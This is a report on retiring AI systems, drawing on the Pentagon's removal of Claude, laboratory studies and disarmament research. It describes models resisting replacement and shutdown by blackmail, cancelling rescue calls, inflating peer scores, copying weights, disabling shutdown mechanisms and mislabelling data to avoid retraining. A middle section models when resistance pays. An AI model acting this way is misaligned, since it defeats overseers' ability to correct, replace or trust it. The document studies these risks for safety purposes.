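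The Pentagon therefore spent months relying in combat on a product it had described as an unacceptable risk. Critics could take this as a sign that the risk was never the real reason for the ban. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former national security officials made a related argument in court, saying that the label was a pretext because the punishment came before the formal justification. The delay does not prove that the ban was a pretext, because an organisation can sincerely think a system is dangerous and still judge that cutting it off during a war would be worse.

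### Resistance from users

In February, before the ban, a senior Pentagon official predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)). Some of the difficulty came from staff who did not want to lose it. Many military users considered Claude better than the alternatives, and by 19 March some were deliberately delaying the switch while others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle, according to Air Force Times (2026).

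Nobody reports that these users sabotaged anything, so they were not spoilers in Stedman's sense. Still, a person who expects the old system to return has a reason to leave its connections in place, which makes the removal less complete. The users' warnings were also too pessimistic, at least about speed. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gives their estimate, and the department says it finished in well under half that time. It may have finished sooner because it replaced the model before rebuilding everything that had depended on it.

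Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude resisted removal. According to the court that later upheld the ban, its restrictions had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests, but refusing a task is different from acting to stay in service. Claude also had little opportunity to resist. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts freely, and said it had no connection to weapons. Removing an agent with its own credentials and running jobs would carry risks that the Pentagon did not face.

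### Conflicting reports about Maven

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected the remaining work to move by the end of the month.

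On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's other sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, said Claude had been in use until very recently, including for operations against Iran. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of the BBC's report, dates this use to late September and says Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account, says use ended in early October. Both accounts rely on the BBC's investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

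Whether the Pentagon was late depends on exactly when it last used Claude. Genbeta says nobody has explained why the removal ran more than a month past Hegseth's deadline, but Davies had already moved the deadline to 29 September in an April memo. If the last use was in late September, the department may have finished on time. If it was in October, the department missed the new deadline by a few days, unless Davies had granted an exemption.

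Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right about Maven. Most of its users may have switched to other models months earlier while Claude stayed available to some commands. "Transitioned" could mean that a replacement was working, while the BBC's sources may have meant that Claude had not been removed. One side may also have been wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as a success, while former officials may have been repeating what colleagues told them. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) says that the department was still testing replacements for its classified systems on 8 June. Unless Maven moved ahead of other systems, its work must have moved soon after that date to have done so "months" before 10 September.

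Four kinds of record would help to settle the matter:

- Maven's logs of requests to Claude, with the date of the last one and the command that made it;
- the date on which staff disabled Maven's credentials for Claude, and the result of a later test;
- the exemptions that Davies granted, with their expiry dates;
- Palantir's bills for Claude on classified systems.

The logs would be the best evidence, because an inspector could use them to check whether people are using a model or it is only installed. They are presumably secret, but an inspector with a security clearance could read them and publish only the dates, much as Northern Ireland's commissioners reported on weapons without revealing how many there were.

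Michael also did not say what his figure of 90 percent counts. It could refer to systems, users, tasks or requests to the model. If 90 of 100 systems have moved but the other 10 handle half of all requests, the job is only half done when measured by requests. Defense One reported that in February the department was still asking its commands how much they used Claude. Without a count from the start, nobody outside the department can tell what the remaining 10 percent contained.

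### Relying on one model

Michael said on 10 September that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and would have been even without its dispute with Anthropic. Another company might have taken the lead in the meantime, he said, leaving the military with an inferior tool.

The department had not set out to depend on one supplier. In July 2025 it gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But Claude was the only one of their models that it put on classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy, so the other contracts gave the Pentagon no fallback there. Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business in November 2024 to bring Claude to these networks. In March 2026 Michael acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded", and said that other AI companies had been slower to send engineers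 to work alongside their customers (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This does not by itself protect classified work, since GenAI.mil handles unclassified tasks. Michael says that Maven's users much prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than both, though no published test supports these claims.

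Having several models protects an organisation only if it can switch between them. It needs a second model that has passed the security reviews, workflows that staff have tried on both, and people who know how each one fails. This costs money every year, and each extra supplier adds credentials and connections that someone will eventually have to remove. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if they all impose the same limits. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, then hurriedly added restrictions on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public.

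### The court rulings and what a reversal would require

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had used two different laws to label it a risk. The courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the last day of Hegseth's original six months. She found that the government could stop using Claude if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but could not punish the company by labelling it a risk and telling contractors to cut unrelated ties. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes her order as a permanent block on those measures. The removal continued despite the ruling. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

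The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found ample support for the claim that Claude posed a risk, since the department could not be sure that the model would do what it needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

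Congress gave the Washington court sole authority over challenges under one of the two laws. The former officials who support Anthropic say that the court's decision therefore governs the whole country unless the court changes it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not announced whether it would. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

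Before either ruling, Breaking Defense warned that a defeat for the government could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. Judge Lin's order suggests a narrower result. If Anthropic wins, a court may cancel the label, the memos and the certificates that contractors had to sign, but leave the Pentagon free not to use Claude. Contractors could then use Claude again where their contracts allow it.

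Bringing Claude back into classified systems would take much more than a ruling. Anthropic and the Pentagon would have to agree on the terms they could not settle in February. Staff would need to put the current version through security review, restore its access and rebuild the workflows they had since adapted to other models. They would also have to learn what errors it makes, because it would probably be newer than the version they had removed. Contractors that kept a record of each connection they removed could reverse the work far more easily than those that only signed the form.

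## What to offer a system that might resist retirement

No one has reported that Claude tried to stay in service when the Pentagon removed it. In laboratory tests, however, Claude and other models have sometimes acted to prevent their own replacement, even by blackmail. An owner that expects resistance can take away the system's means to resist, or train it to accept retirement. The owner can also offer the system something in return, as DDR programmes do with fighters.

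### Models that act against their replacement

The best-known evidence comes from "Agentic Misalignment", a study Anthropic published in June 2025. As the law professor Peter Salib (2025) describes it in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated firm, where each model handled email and could send its own messages. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model and was having an affair.

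Five models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79 to 96 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent when it learned that its replacement would have different goals. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time on average, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

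No model blackmailed anyone in the control runs without a threat of replacement, so the threat clearly made a difference. But the blackmail rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately closed off milder options. Some versions included emails in which colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. Some may also have recognised the scenario as a test, although models that suspected a test behaved better.

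Newer Claude models do much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it reported that the model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. That measure also covers deception and helping users do harm, so it does not show how the model reacts to being replaced.

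### Models that protect other models

Some models also act to keep other models running. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) describes experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They asked seven models to assess another model's work or manage the files that held its weights. If the model did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. Nothing in the instructions suggested preventing the shutdown.

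All seven models sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its scores or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had worked well together before. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model should have a chance to appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when it knew of another model, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent when it did not.

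In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested a related situation. In a fictional research project, a team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, even though the AI agent running the experiment had objected. Twelve models each took the agent's role in 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, stopped or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

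These figures do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers were searching for failures and had developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also suspected more often than any other that it was being tested. Still, an owner should have a person check the result when one AI system decides whether another should retire or deletes its files. An offer to the retiring system may also have no effect on the others, which may not know about it.

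### A goal or a reaction to the prompt

An offer makes most sense if the system wants something. Researchers disagree about whether these experiments show that.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines a study by Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive on resistance to shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told it that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

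Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of a general drive to survive, because it involved only one task, no serious harm was at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. Models told to finish a task, with no reason to think that shutdown matters more, may just be following that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later ended the resistance in three models without offering them anything. It disappeared when the researchers told the models exactly how to shut themselves down, and also when they explained that the models were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them.

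Other findings also suggest that scheming depends on the prompt. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming, found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the instructions was the main trigger. With such a goal, four models, all older ones, schemed in 74 to 81 percent of runs. Another Google DeepMind study, described by Jeremy Kahn, found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished once researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal.

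Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in training. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools to act. They argue that Claude treated the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

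Salib, however, points out that models in the 2025 study still blackmailed Kyle when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their aims. The experiments on protecting other models did not stress the importance of a goal either. Dawn Song, who led them, says her team doesn't know why the models did this. Possible explanations in their paper include role-playing, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models.

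Why a system resists retirement affects which remedy is likely to work. If the resistance comes from unclear instructions, the owner should write clearer ones. If the model is acting out a story, an offer might help by giving the story a peaceful ending, though this wouldn't be bargaining, which requires a system that weighs gains and losses.

### Liberian fighters waiting for a payment

An experiment in Liberia gives some evidence about which kinds of offer work on people. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan studied men who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations several years after the civil war. More than 70 percent had been fighters. The details below come from *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials.

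A charity recruited 1,123 men whom it considered the greatest security risks. The researchers chose 640 of them at random to be offered three to four months at a residential farming school, with literacy classes, counselling, meals and clothes. Graduates could then settle in any community they chose, with help getting land and about $125 worth of tools and supplies. The whole programme cost about $1,275 per man.

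Fourteen months after the programme ended, the comparison group spent almost 16 hours a week on illicit mining, logging and rubber tapping. Men who had been offered the programme spent 18 percent fewer hours on this work, but they were just as likely to do some of it. The programme had no effect on their attitudes to violence or democracy.

A supply problem left about a third of the participants without some of their tools and supplies, so the programme promised them cash of equal value later. These men cut their illicit hours by 32 percent, compared with 15 percent for those who had received everything on time, a difference of nearly three hours a week. The men promised cash also had less to do with recruiters hiring mercenaries for the conflict in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

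According to J-PAL, the men did not want to leave their villages and miss the payment. Waiting for his tools gives a man a reason not to leave for the mines, and that reason ends once he has them. But the men whose tools were delayed spent less time farming.

This evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The supply problem, not the lottery, determined who had to wait, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The men also reported their own behaviour, and few in either group had much contact with recruiters. The programme paid the cash only after the final survey, so nobody knows whether the men kept away from recruiters once they had it.

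The finding suggests offering an AI system a continuing benefit that it would lose by resisting. A single favour before retirement gives it no reason to cooperate afterwards. But unlike a demobilized fighter, who remains free to act, a stored model does nothing until someone runs it, so the owner mainly needs its cooperation before and during the shutdown.

### When an offer changes the outcome

Suppose a system compares the likely results of accepting retirement and resisting it. Let a be the value of the offer to the system and c its credibility, meaning the probability, in the system's estimate, that the owner will keep the promise. Let s be the chance that resistance succeeds, r the value of staying in service, and L the loss if resistance fails. The system accepts when

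c·a > s·r − (1 − s)·L.

With invented values of a = 10, r = 100, L = 20 and c = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If resistance has a 20 percent chance of success, it is worth 20 − 16 = 4, and the system accepts. At 30 percent, resistance is worth 30 − 14 = 16, and the system resists. It would still resist if it trusted the promise completely, because accepting would then be worth only 10.

With these numbers, the offer changes the system's decision only within a narrow range of odds. Without an offer, the system would accept retirement if its chance of resisting successfully were below 16.7 percent. A half-trusted offer raises that limit to 20.8 percent, and a fully trusted one raises it to 25 percent.

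For a system that starts with a 30 percent chance of success, the table shows how much each value would have to change, on its own, for the system to accept the offer.

| What the owner changes | Starting value | Value needed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that resistance succeeds, s | 0.30 | below about 0.21 | Remove access, guard the weights |
| Value of the offer, a | 10 | above 32 | Offer more |
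| Value of staying in service, r | 100 | below about 63 | Train the system to care less about it |
| Loss if resistance fails, L | 20 | above about 36 | Threaten a worse outcome |

In this example, removing access is the most practical choice. The owner would have to cut the system's chance of resisting successfully by about a third, whereas improving the offer instead would mean more than tripling its value. Threats are also of limited use, because a system that already expects to be shut down may have little left to lose.

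A real owner would not know any of these numbers. The system would also act on its own estimate of its chance of success, so a system that overrates its abilities may resist when it has no real chance. And the calculation does not apply to a model that resists because the prompt reads like a story. It still shows that an offer works best when the owner has already removed most of the system's means to resist.

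### What Anthropic has promised its models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of any later model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before a model retires, staff interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it has about future models, and store the interview report alongside the weights. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

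Anthropic gave several reasons for taking care over how it retires models, including the value of old models to users and researchers, the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally, and safety. In tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it behaved badly when it had no other option. Anthropic concluded that it should train models to react better and also make retirement itself less alarming to them.

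Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it in the Claude app, and developers can apply for access. In its interview, the model showed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic planned to review the model's essays without editing them and post one every week for at least three months.

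Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. By December 2026, its *Model deprecations* listed several more retirements, including Claude Opus 4 in June and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, still cites its commitment to keep the weights, and hopes to make old models publicly available again one day.

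Some evidence suggests that this offer matches what Claude models say they want. *Model Welfare*, a set of notes on the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, says that several Claude models rated 18 topics and gave their lowest ratings to their own retirement and their lack of a say in their successors. The notes also say that Mythos Preview found retirement acceptable if Anthropic archived the weights instead of deleting them. But Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its plan to preserve weights, so the model may be repeating what it learned there.

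Unlike the delayed payment in Liberia, Anthropic's promise to keep the weights has no conditions, so a model that resisted and failed would benefit from it too. In the example above, this changes the result at a 20 percent chance of success. Accepting is still worth 5, but a failed attempt is now worth −15 instead of −20 because the system still has the offer. Resistance is therefore worth 20 − 12 = 8, so a system that would have accepted the conditional offer resists when the offer is unconditional.

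Anthropic has good reason not to threaten a model with deletion, since a model that resisted is the one an investigator would want to study. It could instead offer the model extras, such as continued public access, only if it does not resist. Anthropic would probably withdraw these from a dangerous model anyway.

### A permitted way to object

The owner can also give a system a harmless way to disagree, which takes very little effort. Lynch and colleagues tested this in another experiment. They asked models to read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and to label whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". The prompt warned that this answer would be used to train future models not to refuse in that way.

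Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 percent of cases. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, the figure fell to 16.7 percent. The model's answers therefore depended partly on the consequences it expected.

The researchers then added a third option, declining to give a label. Wrong answers from Mythos Preview fell to 4.4 percent. Other Claude models improved less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered wrongly in 26.7 percent of cases. None of the Claude models gave the correct answer, and they mostly declined. The option therefore made most of the disagreement visible, though the work still was not done.

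A stricter definition of compliance, with no third option, reduced wrong answers nearly as much, to 6.7 percent for Mythos Preview. Many of the remaining responses were again refusals, which staff had to find in ordinary text. An owner can give a system both clear instructions and a formal way to decline.

The owner could give an agent facing retirement a way to report that a deadline is unsafe or that its successor is not ready. These reports might reveal real problems, since the old agent may have information about jobs missing from the inventory. The owner should make clear in advance that an objection does not by itself postpone the shutdown.

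### Objections to making offers

If an owner gives a system better terms after it threatens someone, other systems and the people who use them may learn that threats work. Stedman found a similar problem in peace processes, where mediators too readily gave spoilers what they asked for. The owner can reduce the danger by setting the terms before any dispute, applying them to every system and refusing to improve them under pressure, so that a system gains nothing by threatening. Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights largely meets this standard, although the company separately decided to give one model, Claude Opus 3, special treatment.

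The system may also have no way to check what it hears. In the 2025 blackmail tests, Kyle assured Claude Opus 4 that its successor would have the same priorities. Salib reports that Claude dismissed this in its written reasoning as something that "cannot be verified". The doubt was justified because the whole scenario was invented. Developers often test models with false stories about shutdown, so a model with information about such tests has reason to doubt a real offer.

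An owner can become more credible by publishing its promises and keeping them over several retirements, since later models may learn about this record from their training data. But those models still depend on text that people choose to show them. Anthropic accepts that a model's answers in a retirement interview may depend on whether it trusts the company and believes the interview is real.

A promise to preserve a system's weights can also fail if the developer goes out of business. Anthropic's 2025 commitment covers only the company's lifetime, and a bankrupt developer might have to sell its models to pay its debts. According to Jeremy Kahn, the document that describes Claude's intended character goes further and says that Anthropic will look for ways to preserve weights even if it closes. But that is a statement of intent, which a buyer might not share. A stronger arrangement would give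 an independent trustee a copy of the weights and enough money to store them, with a contract that binds any new owner. However, this would create another copy that someone could steal.

The most serious objection is that developers could train systems not to mind retirement, which would make offers unnecessary. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can greatly reduce bad behavior. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests including the blackmail test. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. It fell to nearly zero after training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

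The same research gives a reason not to rely on training alone. Models trained on scenarios similar to the tests did well on those tests, but could still misbehave in other situations. A developer might then believe it had solved the problem when it had only made the problem harder to detect. Thorstad adds that some ways of designing systems to accept shutdown make them considerably worse at their work. Since storing weights costs little, a developer can train its models and still keep the promise as a precaution. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, so it would depend mainly on removing access.

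### Legal rights as a safety measure

Some scholars think that a company's promises will never be enough and that the law should give AI systems rights. Their argument concerns future systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as people can. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin with an AI system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals when a new one would share 80 percent. The owner will want to switch, and the old system can foresee this and has reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither did.

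Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system might, for example, provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce many small exchanges, and both sides would then lose future profits if they fought. Courts could not enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, since the victim could not sue afterwards. Salib and Goldstein also argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and each gain for one side would be a loss for the other.

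The argument that trade keeps the peace is weakest at retirement, because it depends on both sides expecting more trade, and a system about to be switched off can expect none. Any contract with it would have to provide benefits after shutdown, such as funding its storage or running it again for a few hours each year. Compensating the system with computing power before retirement could also be risky, because it might raise the system's chance of resisting successfully.

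*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI system should own its weights and the computers it needs to exist. The current owner could then no longer lock up or delete the weights on its own authority, and would lose its main advantage over a system that refuses to retire. The proposal leaves open how to count systems that can be copied, so it is unclear which copy would own what.

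Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among critics who worry that rights would make a dangerous AI system harder to stop. Alexander and Simon reply that the law already lets governments restrict people's freedom to protect others, through quarantine and detention before trial. They argue that under US law, even an AI system with a right to exist could be suspended if someone kept its weights and current state, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not support such rights for today's models or advocate building systems that would qualify.

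On this view, keeping the weights may not be enough. An agent's state includes its memory, which an owner may want to delete because it contains customers' personal data. The owner would have to decide whether the stored system would still count as the same system without that memory.

Others object to treating AI systems like people. Alexander and Simon cite Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argued in 2010 that giving robots personhood dehumanizes people. A retirement interview could encourage the same mistake. Claude Opus 3 told Anthropic that it was "at peace" with its retirement. Staff could mistake this for consent, though a model trained to be agreeable might say it whatever its situation. Staff who take such statements literally could also feel obliged to delay an urgent shutdown when a model says it is afraid.

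Salib and Goldstein's case depends only on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious. An owner can also focus on behavior in interviews, by repeating them with different wording and from different starting points. If the answers change with the wording, staff have little reason to treat them as stable preferences. If a model consistently objects to one part of the plan, staff should check whether it also acts on that objection in tests.

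## Users, operators and other agents that depend on the system

Even if an AI system does not resist retirement, its users may object, and other software may stop working without it. The owner has to decide whether to end each of these relationships, keep it, or pass it to a successor. Research on former fighters in Colombia can help because it examines which relationships draw people back into crime.

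### Wartime ties in Colombia

*Wartime ties and the social logic of crime* (Daly, Paler and Samii, 2020) studied whether former fighters who kept up their wartime contacts were more likely to commit crimes, looking separately at ties to former commanders and to fellow fighters.

In 2013 and 2014, three researchers surveyed 1,158 former paramilitaries and guerrillas, chosen at random both in and out of prison, and they describe the work on Good Authority, a political science website. Respondents filled in their own answers to the sensitive questions. Prosecutors' records suggested that 11 percent had been involved in crime, but combining the records with the survey raised the estimate to 24 percent.

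Both kinds of tie predicted crime, but lack of work did not. The researchers think wartime comrades pass on criminal skills and make crime seem acceptable.

It is less clear whether ties to commanders or to fellow fighters matter more. Writing for Good Authority, the researchers put most of the blame on senior and mid-ranking commanders, who "lead the rest to crime". An earlier report from the same project, Fundación Ideas para la Paz's *Retorno a la legalidad o reincidencia de excombatientes en Colombia* (2014), gives at least as much weight to fellow fighters. People in touch with old comrades were more likely to commit crimes, to sympathise with crime and to be vulnerable to recruitment. Contact with commanders was associated with committing crimes and with vulnerability to recruitment, but not with sympathy for crime.

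Former fighters may stay in touch with old comrades because they already plan to commit crimes, so the link between contact and crime does not prove that contact causes crime. *Peer Effects and Recidivism* (Vásquez-Cortés, 2024) addresses this problem using records of more than 16,000 former paramilitaries. When the price of gold rose, illegal mining paid better, and police arrested more former fighters in mining areas. Arrests also rose among their wartime comrades elsewhere, where the local economy had not changed. This second rise came from crimes that usually take several people, such as drug trafficking. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, but this is better evidence that comrades influence one another.

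Even so, the researchers do not recommend cutting every tie. Daly and her colleagues warned that trying to break up the networks of the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, could push its members back to war. They suggested winning over the commanders, who could then lead their followers into civilian life. Fundación Ideas para la Paz advised officials to map each person's contacts, strengthen the helpful ones and replace the risky ones. Family ties are often helpful, as Kaplan and Nussio also found.

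### Which of an AI system's ties to cut

An owner can sort a system's relationships in a similar way, by asking whether each one could put the old system back to work.

| Relationship | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents that send it tasks | Redirect them to the successor, then block the old route | A single task could start the old system again |
| Staff who can restart it | Remove their access but record what they know | Their knowledge helps the successor and any later investigation |
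| Users' files, instructions and past conversations | Transfer them | Users need them to carry on their work |
| Users' contact with one another | Leave it alone | Users may organise if they wish, and may notice faults that the owner missed |

The comparison with Colombia is weak for ordinary users, because a former fighter's old comrades can commit crimes with him, while a person who is fond of a chatbot is usually no danger to anyone. The owner has good reason to cut off access to the old system, but little reason to interfere with people's feelings about it.

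### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users opposing a model's retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a timeline. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to the older model. During the GPT-5 launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

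Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained OpenAI had broken their way of working without warning. Others felt they had lost a source of comfort, and one such post on Reddit received 10,000 upvotes. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. He called it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

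OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, but in September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered a warmer style and better help with creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time OpenAI kept to its date. It said that business and education customers could use the model until 3 April within Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. The model also stayed available through the API, which other software uses to call OpenAI's models.

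Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that the 0.1 percent figure meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be several times higher, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The percentage may also include people on free plans, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

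### What the protesters said

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages and posted on X by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the 57,419 posts whose meaning was clear enough into categories that Wu had defined.

The most common theme, at 15 percent of posts, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Users' experiences with GPT-4o were almost as common, also at 15 percent, followed by organising the protest at 11 percent. Only 2 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives to the model.

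About 40 percent of posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and 48 percent made a specific demand. The table shows the most common reasons and demands. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could contain several.

| Reason (share of posts giving any) | Demand (share of posts making any) |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship, 37% | Explanations and accountability from OpenAI, 46% |
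| Style and quality of its answers, 31% | Continued or restored access, 42% |
| Users' rights, 29% | An end to changes in how the model behaved, 21% |
| No equivalent replacement, 28% | More control over the choice of model, 20% |
| Public interest or ethics, 25% | An end to stigma against users and their ties to AI, 13% |

Users asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1 percent of the posts that contained a demand. They asked OpenAI to account for its decisions in more posts than they asked for the model back, so better communication might have met some of the demands even without the model's return.

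These figures describe the protesters, not all GPT-4o users. Someone who switched happily to GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and the average account posted almost ten times. The classification of the posts is also uncertain. Wu has so far reported checks only on the reasons assigned to posts, using 200 posts and one human coder, and agreement on the exact combination of reasons was limited.

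*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest more closely. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts they had collected from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 13 percent of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent described attachment to it. One user had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

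Six percent of posts both discussed work and expressed attachment, which is nearly half of the posts about work. An owner who plans to give business users a technical guide and everyone else a sympathetic message would therefore misjudge many users.

Lai also examined how the protesters wrote about losing their choice of model. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made an argument about rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that used milder language or didn't mention choice. Expressions of grief did not become more common in the same way. This suggests that people object to how a company makes a change as well as to the loss itself, but only 31 posts used the strongest language.

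### Whether the newer models were an adequate replacement

Many users argued that a newer model is not always a replacement for the old one. Wu finds this persuasive, because people learn over months how to get what they need from a particular model, and some of that knowledge is useless with its successor. A higher average can also hide losses for some users. If a new model raises the quality of results by 10 points for 90 percent of users and lowers it by 30 points for the rest, the average still rises by 6 points.

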